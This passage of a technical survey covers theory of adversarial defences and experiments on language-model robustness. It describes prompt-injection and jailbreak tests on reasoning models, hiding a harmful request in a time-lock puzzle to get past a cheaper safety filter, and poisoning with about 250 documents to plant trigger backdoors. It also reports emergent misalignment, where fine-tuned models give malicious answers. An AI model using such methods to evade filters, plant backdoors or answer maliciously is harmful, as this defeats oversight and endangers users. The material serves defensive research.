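An attacker may not be limited to small changes. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker study the model and then replace any of the test inputs with anything. A learner that has to answer every input cannot avoid errors in this setting, since the attacker could find one input it gets wrong and use it for all n test inputs. The learner may therefore decline to classify some inputs, but it should rarely decline natural ones.

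For threshold functions, a learner only has to decline inputs in the gap around the boundary, where the label can't be determined from the training samples. This fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose that fraud corresponds to some unknown interval of risk scores and that the training set contains no fraud. The interval could then lie between any two neighbouring training scores, so a learner that declined every input with an undetermined label would decline almost everything. If the learner has access to the whole batch of test inputs, it only has to decline those in stretches that contain many test scores but no training scores.

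Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, Rejectron, for any class of VC dimension d:

1. Train a model h that fits all n training samples.
2. Look for another function c in the class that agrees with h on every training sample but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.
3. Decline to classify every input on which c and h disagree, and remove these from the batch.
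4. Repeat until no such c exists, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

The true function also fits all the training samples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the algorithm could use the true function as c, so it would not have stopped. Natural inputs are mostly safe, because the algorithm never declines a training sample and natural inputs come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of test inputs with a wrong answer and the fraction of natural inputs declined are both at most

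√((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10 and a limit of 1%, this takes about 4.6 million training samples and as many test inputs, roughly 300 times as many as when the attacker can only shift inputs slightly. Much of this data requirement is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove that, for some classes, every learner needs at least order d/ε² training samples and order d/ε² test inputs, whereas ordinary learning needs order d/ε samples up to logarithmic factors.

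Both transductive methods need a large batch of test inputs. An active defender that receives a single input has no such batch, and its only advantages are fresh samples and extra computing time.

### Disagreement as an alarm

In a classification task, every input has exactly one valid answer, so if an active defender's late answer differs from the published model's, at least one of them is wrong. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss use this to turn any active adversarial defence for classification into an adversarial defence, which fixes its model and its flagging rule in advance.

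Suppose the active defence publishes a model f and a rule R, and later computes an answer y. The new defence works as follows:

1. Draw all the samples in advance, including those the active defence would have drawn after the attack. Train and publish the same model f.
2. Toss a fair coin and store the result in the private string, along with the extra samples.
3. If the coin landed heads, flag an input x whenever R would flag it.
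4. If it landed tails, compute y privately and flag x whenever y differs from f(x).

The attacker knows this procedure but not the private string. The procedure works because an active defence must, against every attacker, either distinguish attacks from ordinary inputs or answer them correctly most of the time. If R's flagging rates on attacks and ordinary inputs differ by c, the new rule's rates differ by at least c/2 on average, because the coin lands heads half the time.

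Now suppose that the active defence instead answers correctly, so that y is wrong on an attack with probability below s. Let a be the probability that the attack fools f. Then y and f(x) disagree on attacks with probability at least a − s. On ordinary inputs, f is wrong with probability at most ε + δ and y with probability at most δ, so they disagree with probability at most ε + 2δ. After allowing for the coin, the flagging rates differ on average by at least

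(a − s − ε − 2δ)/2.

Either a is small and f is robust, or a is large and the rule distinguishes the attack from ordinary inputs. If ε and δ are 1% and s is 5%, an attacker who fools f half the time causes a disagreement on at least 45% of attacks when the coin lands tails, compared with at most 3% of ordinary inputs. Averaged over the coin flip, the difference is at least 21 percentage points.

The coin is necessary because flagging an input whenever either test flags it could fail. R may flag attacks less often than ordinary inputs, which could cancel out the effect of the disagreement test flagging them more often.

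The new defence needs about as many samples as the training and answering steps of the active defence together. A defender who trains on K samples and would draw √K more after the attack can instead prepare the defence in advance with K + √K samples. Gluch and Goldwasser had proved a similar equivalence in 2025 for batches of inputs. Their detector flags a batch if more than a fraction 4ε of the late answers differ from the model's. The conversion raises the tolerated error to 7ε and the limit on false alarms to 8δ.

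The two defences are equivalent only under definitions where a warning can replace a correct label, so the fixed defence may give a warning where the active one would have given a label.

In the Gaussian task, the private string can be a single secret sample. With 10,000 features, the defender publishes a model learned from one sample and keeps a second sample secret. An attacker who knows θ exactly, but not the secret sample, can push every feature ¼ towards the other class. For a model based on the secret sample, this lowers the typical sum only from 10,000 to 7,500, so that model is still right on more than 99% of attacked inputs. An active defender can answer with this model, and a fixed defence can use it to flag disagreements with the published one. Two samples remain enough as the number of features d grows, whereas a published model that is robust by itself needs order √d samples,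 up to a logarithmic factor. The private model helps only while the sample stays secret, and an attacker who can submit many inputs and watch the responses could gradually work it out.

### Detecting small changes

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a related equivalence for attackers who can move an input only a limited distance. Tramèr's detector either classifies an input or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε for an ordinary input x if it classifies x correctly and never gives a wrong label to anything within ε of x, although it may reject altered inputs. A detector that is robust at distance ε can be converted into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects:

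1. Run the detector on the input x̂ and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it does not reject, and return that input's label.

The search always succeeds when x̂ is within ε/2 of such an x, because the detector does not reject x itself. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

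The reverse conversion turns a classifier robust at distance ε/2 into a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves an input x by up to ε, some point halfway between x and the altered input is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector either gives the altered input the correct label or rejects it.

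For a neural network, searching everything within ε/2 of an input is computationally intractable, so these conversions do not yield practical defences. Gluch and Goldwasser's equivalence has no search step and preserves both running time and the number of samples. It also holds without a limit on how far the attacker may move an input.

Tramèr's conversions use no extra samples, so lower bounds on samples carry over from classifiers to detectors. In the Gaussian task, a detector robust at distance ε needs at least as many samples as a classifier robust at ε/2, which is still of order ε²√d/log d. The bound does not apply to the two-sample defence, because Tramèr's detector must handle every altered input within range, including any that an attacker could find only by knowing the detector's secrets. The two-sample defence fails on some of those inputs, but an attacker without the secret sample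 does not know which ones.

Tramèr also used the equivalence to judge published defences. On CIFAR-10, a detector that achieves 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value implies that a classifier can achieve 90% against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known, but none of the papers mentioned this. By then, Tramèr and other researchers had completely broken many of these detectors in re-evaluations.

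### Attacks that fool every defender

Extra samples and computing time help a defender only if it can learn something from them about the attacker's input, which it can't in a transferable attack. The attacker sends an input without seeing any particular model, and every defender within a given resource limit must answer it and decide whether to flag it. The attack succeeds if all these defenders answer wrongly with probability at least c, and their flagging rates on attacks and ordinary inputs differ by less than s.

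Adversarial inputs designed for one neural network often fool others, but it is hard to prove that an attack fools every defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a task in which one attack does. They use public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each ordinary input consists of the public key, a random bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The true label is the encrypted bit. A model can label ordinary inputs perfectly by copying the visible bit, so it needs no training samples.

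The attacker copies the public key from one sample, then sends a random visible bit with an encryption of another random bit. The two bits differ half the time. A defender who could tell whether they matched, or guess the encrypted bit correctly noticeably more than half the time, would break the encryption. Fresh samples don't help, because the defender can already generate as many as it likes from the public key.

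Any classification task can be given the same weakness. A tax office could attach an encrypted 0 to every return and define the true label so that an encrypted 1 reverses it. Ordinary returns keep their labels, but if an attacker attaches an encrypted random bit, no efficient defender can do better than guess. By contrast, the threshold task has a fixed defence that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

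### A game between circuits

According to a theorem of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or an adversarial defence, if the successful side has roughly the square of the other side's resources. The theorem measures resources by the size of a circuit, which is its number of logic gates and corresponds closely to running time. Suppose circuits of size T can train a model with error at most ε, where ε is below 4%. Up to logarithmic factors and the cost of evaluating the model, at least one of these exists:

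- A transferable attack of size about T², which makes every defender of size about T wrong with probability at least 10ε, while the defender's flagging rates differ by less than ε.
- An adversarial defence of size about T² against every attacker of size about T. The attacker either fools the published model with probability below 25ε or causes the flagging rates to differ by at least ε²/2.

The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks a circuit that produces an input. The defender picks a circuit that answers and flags inputs, and also bets on whether it will flag attacks more or less often than ordinary inputs. Leaving aside a small correction factor, the defender's score is

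Pr[correct answer]/(1 − c) + (difference in flagging rates)/s,

where the difference counts as positive if the defender bet correctly and negative otherwise. Here c = 10ε and s = ε.

Because there are only finitely many circuits of a given size, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies. If both players may choose their circuits at random, the game has a value v. The attacker has a strategy that keeps every defender's expected score to at most v, and the defender has one that guarantees an expected score of at least v against every attacker.

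If v is below 1, the attacker's random choice is a transferable attack. Every defender scores less than 1, even with the right bet, so each one answers correctly with probability below 1 − c, and its flagging rates differ by less than s.

If v is at least 1, the defender's random choice gives an adversarial defence. The defender publishes an ordinary trained model f and keeps a randomly chosen circuit B and a coin toss in the private string. The rule uses either B's flag or a disagreement between B and f, as in the conversion of an active defence. Unlike real attackers, attackers in the game don't see f, so the proof gives them slightly larger circuits, which let them train a copy of f and carry out any attack that a real attacker could.

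A player needs about T² gates because it chooses among circuits at random. An optimal strategy might mix an enormous number of circuits, and the player would have to store them all. Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed in 1994 that choosing with equal probability among relatively few strategies is nearly as good. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies open to the opponent. For circuits of size T, that logarithm is of order T log T, so storing the circuits takes T² gates, up to logarithmic factors. When T is one million, this is hundreds of trillions of gates, even ignoring constants.

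The theorem's defence can be very weak. With ε = 1%, an attacker might fool the model every time and still change the flagging rate by only 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, detecting that difference would take more than a hundred million inputs. The theorem also does not establish which alternative holds for a given task or provide a way to find the circuits, and it guarantees one of the two alternatives only for about half of all input lengths.

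A 2024 theorem had three alternatives: a transferable attack, a defence, or a watermark, which lets a model's owner recognise copies of it by hidden signals in their outputs. For classification, the 2026 version does not need the watermark. If an input fools the published model and its copies but not an independently chosen private circuit, the model and the circuit disagree on it, so the defence can flag it.

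Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss leave open whether the successful side needs a quadratic advantage in classification. For generative tasks, they construct a task with an active defence but no fixed one, which shows that neither alternative has to exist at this gap. This argument cannot settle the question for classification, because the disagreement test would turn the active defence into a fixed one.

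## A generative task where repair takes far less computing time than training

The disagreement test fails in a generative task, where two different answers can both be valid. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a generative task and prove that a defender who trains for S steps can withstand attacks on it by computing for roughly √S more steps on each input. No fixed defence trained for the same number of steps can do so if the published model must take little compute to run. The repair needs no fresh samples and nothing kept from training.

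### A computation with no shortcut

The task is built on a computation that takes a known number of steps and that nobody can speed up. Repeated squaring, for example, starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by some N, and repeats. With N = 1,003, starting from 3 gives 9, 81, 543 and 970. Each step needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. If N has many hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to find the millionth result much faster than by squaring a million times, unless they know the prime factors of N. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this to design time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can read after doing a set amount of computation.

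Gluch and colleagues state their assumption more abstractly, in terms of a non-parallelizing language, which supplies yes-or-no questions of adjustable difficulty τ. A known machine answers a question of difficulty τ in τ steps. A circuit whose longest chain of gates is at most τ^η, for some constant η below 1, does hardly better than guessing, even if it has a great many gates running in parallel.

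The constant η describes how much of the work is unavoidable. If the machine needs a million steps, then with η = 0.9 no shortcut can take fewer than about 250,000, but with η = 0.6 a shortcut might take only about 4,000. The theorem requires η to be above ½.

### Proofs that grow one step at a time

The parties also need to check how far a computation has got without repeating it. After each step, the machine's complete state, called a configuration, fits in a short string. Incrementally verifiable computation, which Paul Valiant introduced in 2008, adds a short proof that this is the correct configuration after ℓ steps. Checking the proof is quick even when ℓ is very large. Anyone who has a configuration and its proof can take one more step and update the proof, and the work this takes barely depends on ℓ.

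The update must also work on other people's proofs, because the defender will continue a computation that the attacker began. The update works this way in schemes where each new proof certifies that the previous one was acceptable. Some schemes lack this property, including one that Moni Naor, Omer Paneth and Guy Rothblum published in 2019.

### Levels that count steps

Each instance of the task is based on one hard question. An input consists of a configuration, its proof and its level ℓ, which is the number of steps the machine takes to reach that configuration. A valid answer is any correctly proved configuration at least √ℓ steps further on, up to a very high cap. For an input at level 100, a correctly proved configuration at level 110 is valid, and so is one at level 5,000. If the proof in the input is false, every answer is valid, so an attacker gains nothing by sending false proofs.

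Half of ordinary inputs are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and fewer than one in a million are above level 20, so a model can be almost perfect on them without running the machine. During training, the defender runs the machine for as long as the budget allows and stores some of the configurations it reaches. The published model returns the first stored configuration that is far enough ahead of the input.

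Half of all inputs are encrypted. Without encryption, the defender could flag any input with an unusually high level. The encryption is homomorphic, so a model can turn an encrypted input into an encrypted answer without decrypting either. Each encrypted sample also includes a secret key. With the key, one can encrypt other inputs to match that sample and decrypt the model's answers to them, but cannot decrypt the sample itself.

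### Climbing until the model fails

The attacker uses these keys to search for an input that the published model cannot answer:

1. Take an unencrypted sample as the current input.
2. Encrypt the current input under one of the keys, run the model on it, decrypt the answer and check its proof.
3. If the answer is valid, make it the current input and return to step 2.
4. If the model fails on a whole series of fresh encryptions of the current input, stop. Half the time, send the defender a new encryption of this input. Otherwise, send an ordinary unencrypted input.

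Every valid answer raises the level ℓ by at least √ℓ, so about 2,000 valid answers are enough to go from level 1 to level one million. The machine finishes at level τ, where its configuration shows the answer to the yes-or-no question. Gluch and colleagues set τ to n·S^(1/η), where n is the length of the question. This puts τ just beyond what training and attack can reach together, so a model that gave valid answers all the way to τ would contradict the hardness assumption.

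To show that the samples drawn by training and the attack don't provide a shortcut, the proof generates them all from scratch. There may be a great many, and generating them one after another could take too long. Generating them in parallel takes about as long as generating one, which is why the proof needs the assumption about parallel computation.

The encryption hides the level of the attacker's input, so the input looks ordinary and any rule flags attacks and ordinary inputs at nearly the same rate. Yet the model gives an invalid answer to at least about a quarter of the attacker's inputs, because half of them are encrypted and the model fails on at least about half of those.

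An attacker can read the highest stored configuration off the published description of the simple model above, encrypt it and submit it, just as it could read k′ off the threshold model. It only needs to climb, which takes longer, when a model's published description conceals what the model contains.

### Continuing from where the attacker stopped

An active defender can repair the answer by running the machine for √ℓ steps from the configuration in the input and updating the proof at each step. If the input is encrypted, the defender does all of this without decrypting it. The attacker may have used all its computing time to reach a high level, but the input contains the result of that work, so the defender only has to do a little more computation.

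The defender must be prepared for any level the attacker might reach. An honest run of S steps reaches at most level S, but the assumption allows some shortcuts, so only levels of τ or more are provably out of reach. The defender therefore needs up to √τ steps, which is S^(1/(2η)) times √n.

Since the defender can't see the level of an encrypted input, it has to do the maximum work on every one, including ordinary inputs that need only a step or two. With S = 10¹² and η = 0.9, a repair takes about 4.6 million steps, leaving out factors that depend on n. That is far fewer steps than training takes, but after about 215,000 encrypted inputs, the repairs have taken as many steps in total as training did.

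The guarantee also covers only one exchange. An attacker who could send each repaired answer back as a new input would gain √ℓ levels each time from the defender's computation, and could eventually reach level τ.

### Why the published model must be cheap

The theorem applies when S is a large enough polynomial in n. It has two parts:

- There is an active defence that uses S steps for training and S^(1/(2η)) steps, times a polynomial in n, for each answer. Against any attacker whose size is a fixed multiple of S, the probability of an invalid answer is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.
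- Take any fixed defence of size S whose published model costs S_E to run. Some attacker of size S^(1/(2η))·S_E, times a polynomial in n, gets an invalid answer nearly a quarter of the time or more, and hardly changes the flagging rate.

The theorem also limits S_E to S^(1−1/(2η)), divided by a polynomial in n. The limit is there because the attacker runs the model about S^(1/(2η)) times. If the total cost exceeded S, the hardness assumption might no longer rule out reaching level τ. For S = 10¹², and again leaving out factors that depend on n, the figures are as follows:

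| η | Steps per repair | Highest model cost the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 0.75 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 million | 215,000 |
| Close to 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

Without some limit of this kind, the separation would disappear. The repair uses no secrets, so a defender could publish the repair procedure as the model. It would withstand attackers however long they studied it, so it would be a fixed defence. The limit rules this out because a repair always takes more computation than the published model is allowed. The active defence has the advantage here because it may use more computation on each answer, and a fixed model with the same allowance would do just as well.

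If the factors that depend on n also multiplied the repair's steps by n³, then at n = 128 each repair would take about two million times as many steps as in the table. With η = 0.9, repair would then take fewer steps than training only if S were above about 10¹⁴. The theorem also assumes that homomorphic encryption takes the same computing time per step however long the computation is. The known way to do this needs a further cryptographic assumption.

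### A task with neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence

The input contains everything the defender needs for the repair, so even a defender who has never trained a model can make it.

This rules out a transferable attack, because the repair procedure is itself a defender with a budget of only about √S, and no attacker with a budget of order S can fool it. The task also has no fixed defence, because by the second part of the theorem every published model with a small computing budget has a weak point.

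Every learnable classification task has one of the two when the gap in resources is roughly quadratic. The new task has neither when the gap is slightly smaller, with S resources on one side and somewhat more than √S on the other.

It is an open question whether every learnable generative task has one or the other with a quadratic gap, or at least a larger polynomial one. The proof for classification treats disagreement between two answers as a sign of error, which fails when different answers, such as levels 110 and 5,000, are both valid for the same input.

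### Experiments with longer reasoning

Gluch and colleagues describe their theorem as formal evidence that more computation when answering can improve robustness. Researchers at OpenAI had already measured this effect. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two reasoning models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned before answering. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

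In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. One attack filled the space with examples of the desired behaviour. Another used a second language model, which made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. Longer attack texts worked better, but for any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model's reasoning time increased. Results were similar when the model had to answer a question using a web page with planted instructions.

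Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five reasoning settings, without knowing which setting they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, but the three settings in between showed no steady trend. When the testers reused prompts that had worked at other settings, 36% of those prompts succeeded at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest. The model resisted attacks better at the highest setting than at the lowest, but its failure rate was still far above the negligible rate in the theorem.

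More reasoning hardly helped when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker told to extract information related to a harmful request usually found, within a few attempts, a phrasing that the model could reasonably answer. A prompt that made the model reason less also raised the attacks' success rate, especially against o1-mini. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

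None of these problems can arise in the constructed task. It has an exact definition of a valid answer, the attacker cannot change the number of steps in a repair, and every step makes progress that anyone can verify. The repair also never consults the trained model. Gluch and colleagues therefore describe the repair as a separate certified computation rather than a model that reasons for longer. They leave open whether any task requires a robust answer to reuse the trained model.

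The clearest experimental gains came from tasks where the theory predicts no separation between active and fixed defences. A mathematical problem with one right answer counts as classification, and in classification any active defence can be converted into a fixed one that uses about the same total resources. The experiments don't contradict this, because they only compared each model with itself at different settings. They are evidence that using more computation on an answer can help, but they don't test whether the best possible fixed defence could do as well.

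### When the gain shrinks or reverses

The benefit of longer reasoning can depend on whether the attacker sees it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and made each reason for set lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). When the researchers judged only the final answer, longer reasoning usually helped. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest length and about 75% at the longest. Its success at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. For plainly harmful requests, length made little difference.

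The trend reversed when they counted a failure wherever malicious or secret text appeared in the reasoning. For planted instructions, R1-Qwen-14B's score fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. This is unsurprising, because if each token has a chance p of revealing such text, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.01%, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

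How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer is. But an attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change the final answer, so reasoning that only mentions those instructions may be harmless. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk, since some models call external tools while they reason. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe call in 100% of cases when the limit was 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when it was 8,000. The repair in the time-based task has no secrets, so an attacker who watched it would learn nothing new.

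Longer reasoning also helps less when a model cannot interpret the attacked input. In the OpenAI experiments, altered photographs fooled an image-reading version of o1 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest reasoning setting. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that extra computation helps more when the training data resemble the parts that make up an attacked input. A model can follow an instruction to resist manipulation only if it can still make sense of the image.

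They tested this on three related models that read images. The first had no training against altered images, the second had some and the third had a great deal. An attacker with full access to each model adjusted an image over 300 steps to make the model produce an insulting refusal. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that text. Telling the most robust model to ignore text in the image raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. The same instruction barely changed the loss for the middle model, from 7.0 to 7.2. The attack succeeded on the least robust model with the instruction but, on average, not without it. Each figure comes from only two runs, and the experiment tested the instruction, not the length of reasoning. But McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, more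 computation. It gained little robustness until they retrained its image-processing part to resist attacks.

The time-based task does not have this dependence on training, because its repair works without any.

Earlier attempts to defend image classifiers at test time had failed. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a range of methods that adjust the model or the input after the input arrives. Under careful attack, none was significantly more robust than a fixed model, and some were weaker than the model they were meant to protect, despite the extra computation. This fits the theoretical result that answering later adds little in classification, but the theorem does not predict it, because the theorem allows a fixed defence to give a warning instead of a correct label, while these methods were supposed to improve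 the labels themselves.

### Filters that are cheaper than the model

Many companies protect a language model with a smaller program that screens prompts before they reach the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter that uses much less computing time than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also find computational barriers to filtering the model's outputs.

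Time-lock puzzles suggest how a filter can fail when it has less computing time than the model it protects. Suppose the model has time to solve a puzzle that takes a million steps, while the filter has time for only a thousand. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and ask the model to solve it and follow the request. The filter cannot distinguish this puzzle from one that hides a harmless message. It could reject all puzzles, but that would block the harmless ones too.

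The result concerns filters outside the model and does not rule out a check that uses as much computation as the model itself. It is also compatible with the repair in the time-based task, which takes more computation than running the published model and does not try to recognise attacks. No efficient rule can pick out the attacker's inputs in that task either, but the defender can still answer them correctly.

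## How few examples have repaired trained neural networks

The repairs that have been proved to work all depend on an exact structure in the task, such as linearity. Nobody knows of such a structure in the tasks that large language models perform, so researchers repair these models by experiment. They mostly use fine-tuning, which briefly continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, one or two hundred examples removed most of an unwanted behaviour. In others, backdoors survived safety training or came back after a few poisoned examples.

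### How many examples plant a backdoor, and how many weaken it

Attackers also need few examples, and the number hardly depends on the amount of clean training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

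The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the model to switch on more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the whole training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Later training on clean data weakened backdoors, but slowly. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and then trained it on at least 1.7 million sequences of clean text. The attack success rate fell gradually, and how fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. The decline was probably slow because clean text contains nothing like the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model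 responds to the trigger.

Far fewer examples were enough when the examples addressed the attacker's target behaviour. To imitate safety training, the researchers treated answering in German as the harmful behaviour and fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers. A defender can do this without knowing the trigger. After 100 examples, about as many as the 90 or 180 poisoned examples used in the attack, the attack success rate was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 such examples brought the rate almost to zero.

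### Realigning GPT-4o

Fine-tuning can also damage a model without any trigger. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same model on secure code and tested it on 44 questions likely to bring out misaligned answers.

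After 35 training steps with four examples each, one answer (0.1%) counted as misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. The paper reports 120 examples and its summary table lists 200, but 35 steps of four examples make 140. By any of these counts, the repair used 2% to 3% as many examples as the training that caused the damage.

Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became rarer, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

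Wang and colleagues suggest that so few examples were enough because the model already knew how to behave well. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, and found one that was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthened this imitation. If so, the repair examples did not have to teach good behaviour from scratch.

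*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of control in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature could lower a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to nearly what it was originally. This needs no further training, but someone has to find the right feature first.

A model can pass a behavioural test even though fine-tuning has begun to push it towards misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but the feature linked to questionable characters was already noticeably more active.

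### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Emergent misalignment is visible in ordinary use, but a backdoor shows itself only when the trigger is present. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, deal with unknown triggers by planting a second backdoor and removing it again. Their target was a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Given a suspect model, the defender does the following:

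1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known phrase, "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. Add ordinary harmful requests with refusals, so that the model does not become harmful in general.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests that contain the phrase, this time with refusals.

The second step also weakens the attacker's backdoor, even though it never uses the attacker's trigger. This may be because different triggers for the same harmful behaviour changed the activity in the models' middle and later layers in similar directions, with a measured cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 1, where 1 means the same direction.

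The researchers tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure, and the attacker had planted it with 200 poisoned examples among more than 20,000. The repair cut the attack success rate from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on refusals alone was much less effective, leaving rates of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers. The repair also lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

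The defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A defender who didn't know the attacker's goal would need many dummy backdoors, and might still leave out the right one.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, mapped this transfer between backdoors in more detail. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, including ones that switched its language, changed its tone, forced capital letters or made it write a fixed sentence. They then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. Each removal took 20 training steps of 1,024 text sequences each. The trigger appeared in 1% of the sequences, or about 205 in total.

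In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German also removed the one for French, as did removing either of the backdoors that controlled capital letters. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. Training on the same amount of clean text without any trigger removed none of them, so the removals depended on the triggered sequences. Gaperon-8B's developers had deliberately given it French and German backdoors during its original training, and removing either one also removed the other.

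Each of the eight triggers was three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any such interruption, which would not help against a different kind of trigger.

### Editing the weights directly

If the defender knows the trigger, fine-tuning may be unnecessary. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger. The average difference gives one direction in each layer, and they edit the weights so that these layers no longer produce activity in that direction. Across six backdoors, the mean attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5% in Qwen3-4B.

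A plain version of this edit made the models less safe, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. For one backdoor in Gemma, the rate of harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit cut the increase to about 6 points.

Fine-tuning on ordinary examples left average attack success rates of 69% and 65% in the two models. Kim and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the known trigger inserted, each paired with a normal answer. The average was then about 30% in both models. This method almost eliminated the backdoors that caused insults or refusals, but those that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The repair examples were general instructions, and what the models learned from them apparently did not carry over to coding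 requests.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, used only 12 clean prompts. They studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. An attacker had trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,000 ordinary examples and 50 poisoned ones. For each part of the adapter, the defender measured how that part's output changed when a phrase followed the prompt, found the direction of the largest change, and removed that direction from the weights.

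The whole process takes less than five seconds. On 1,000 triggered prompts, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to zero. Harmless endings such as "thank you" revealed the direction about as well as the real trigger did. The adapter has so few dimensions that most added phrases affect its output similarly. The method failed on one of the larger models, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the rate fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

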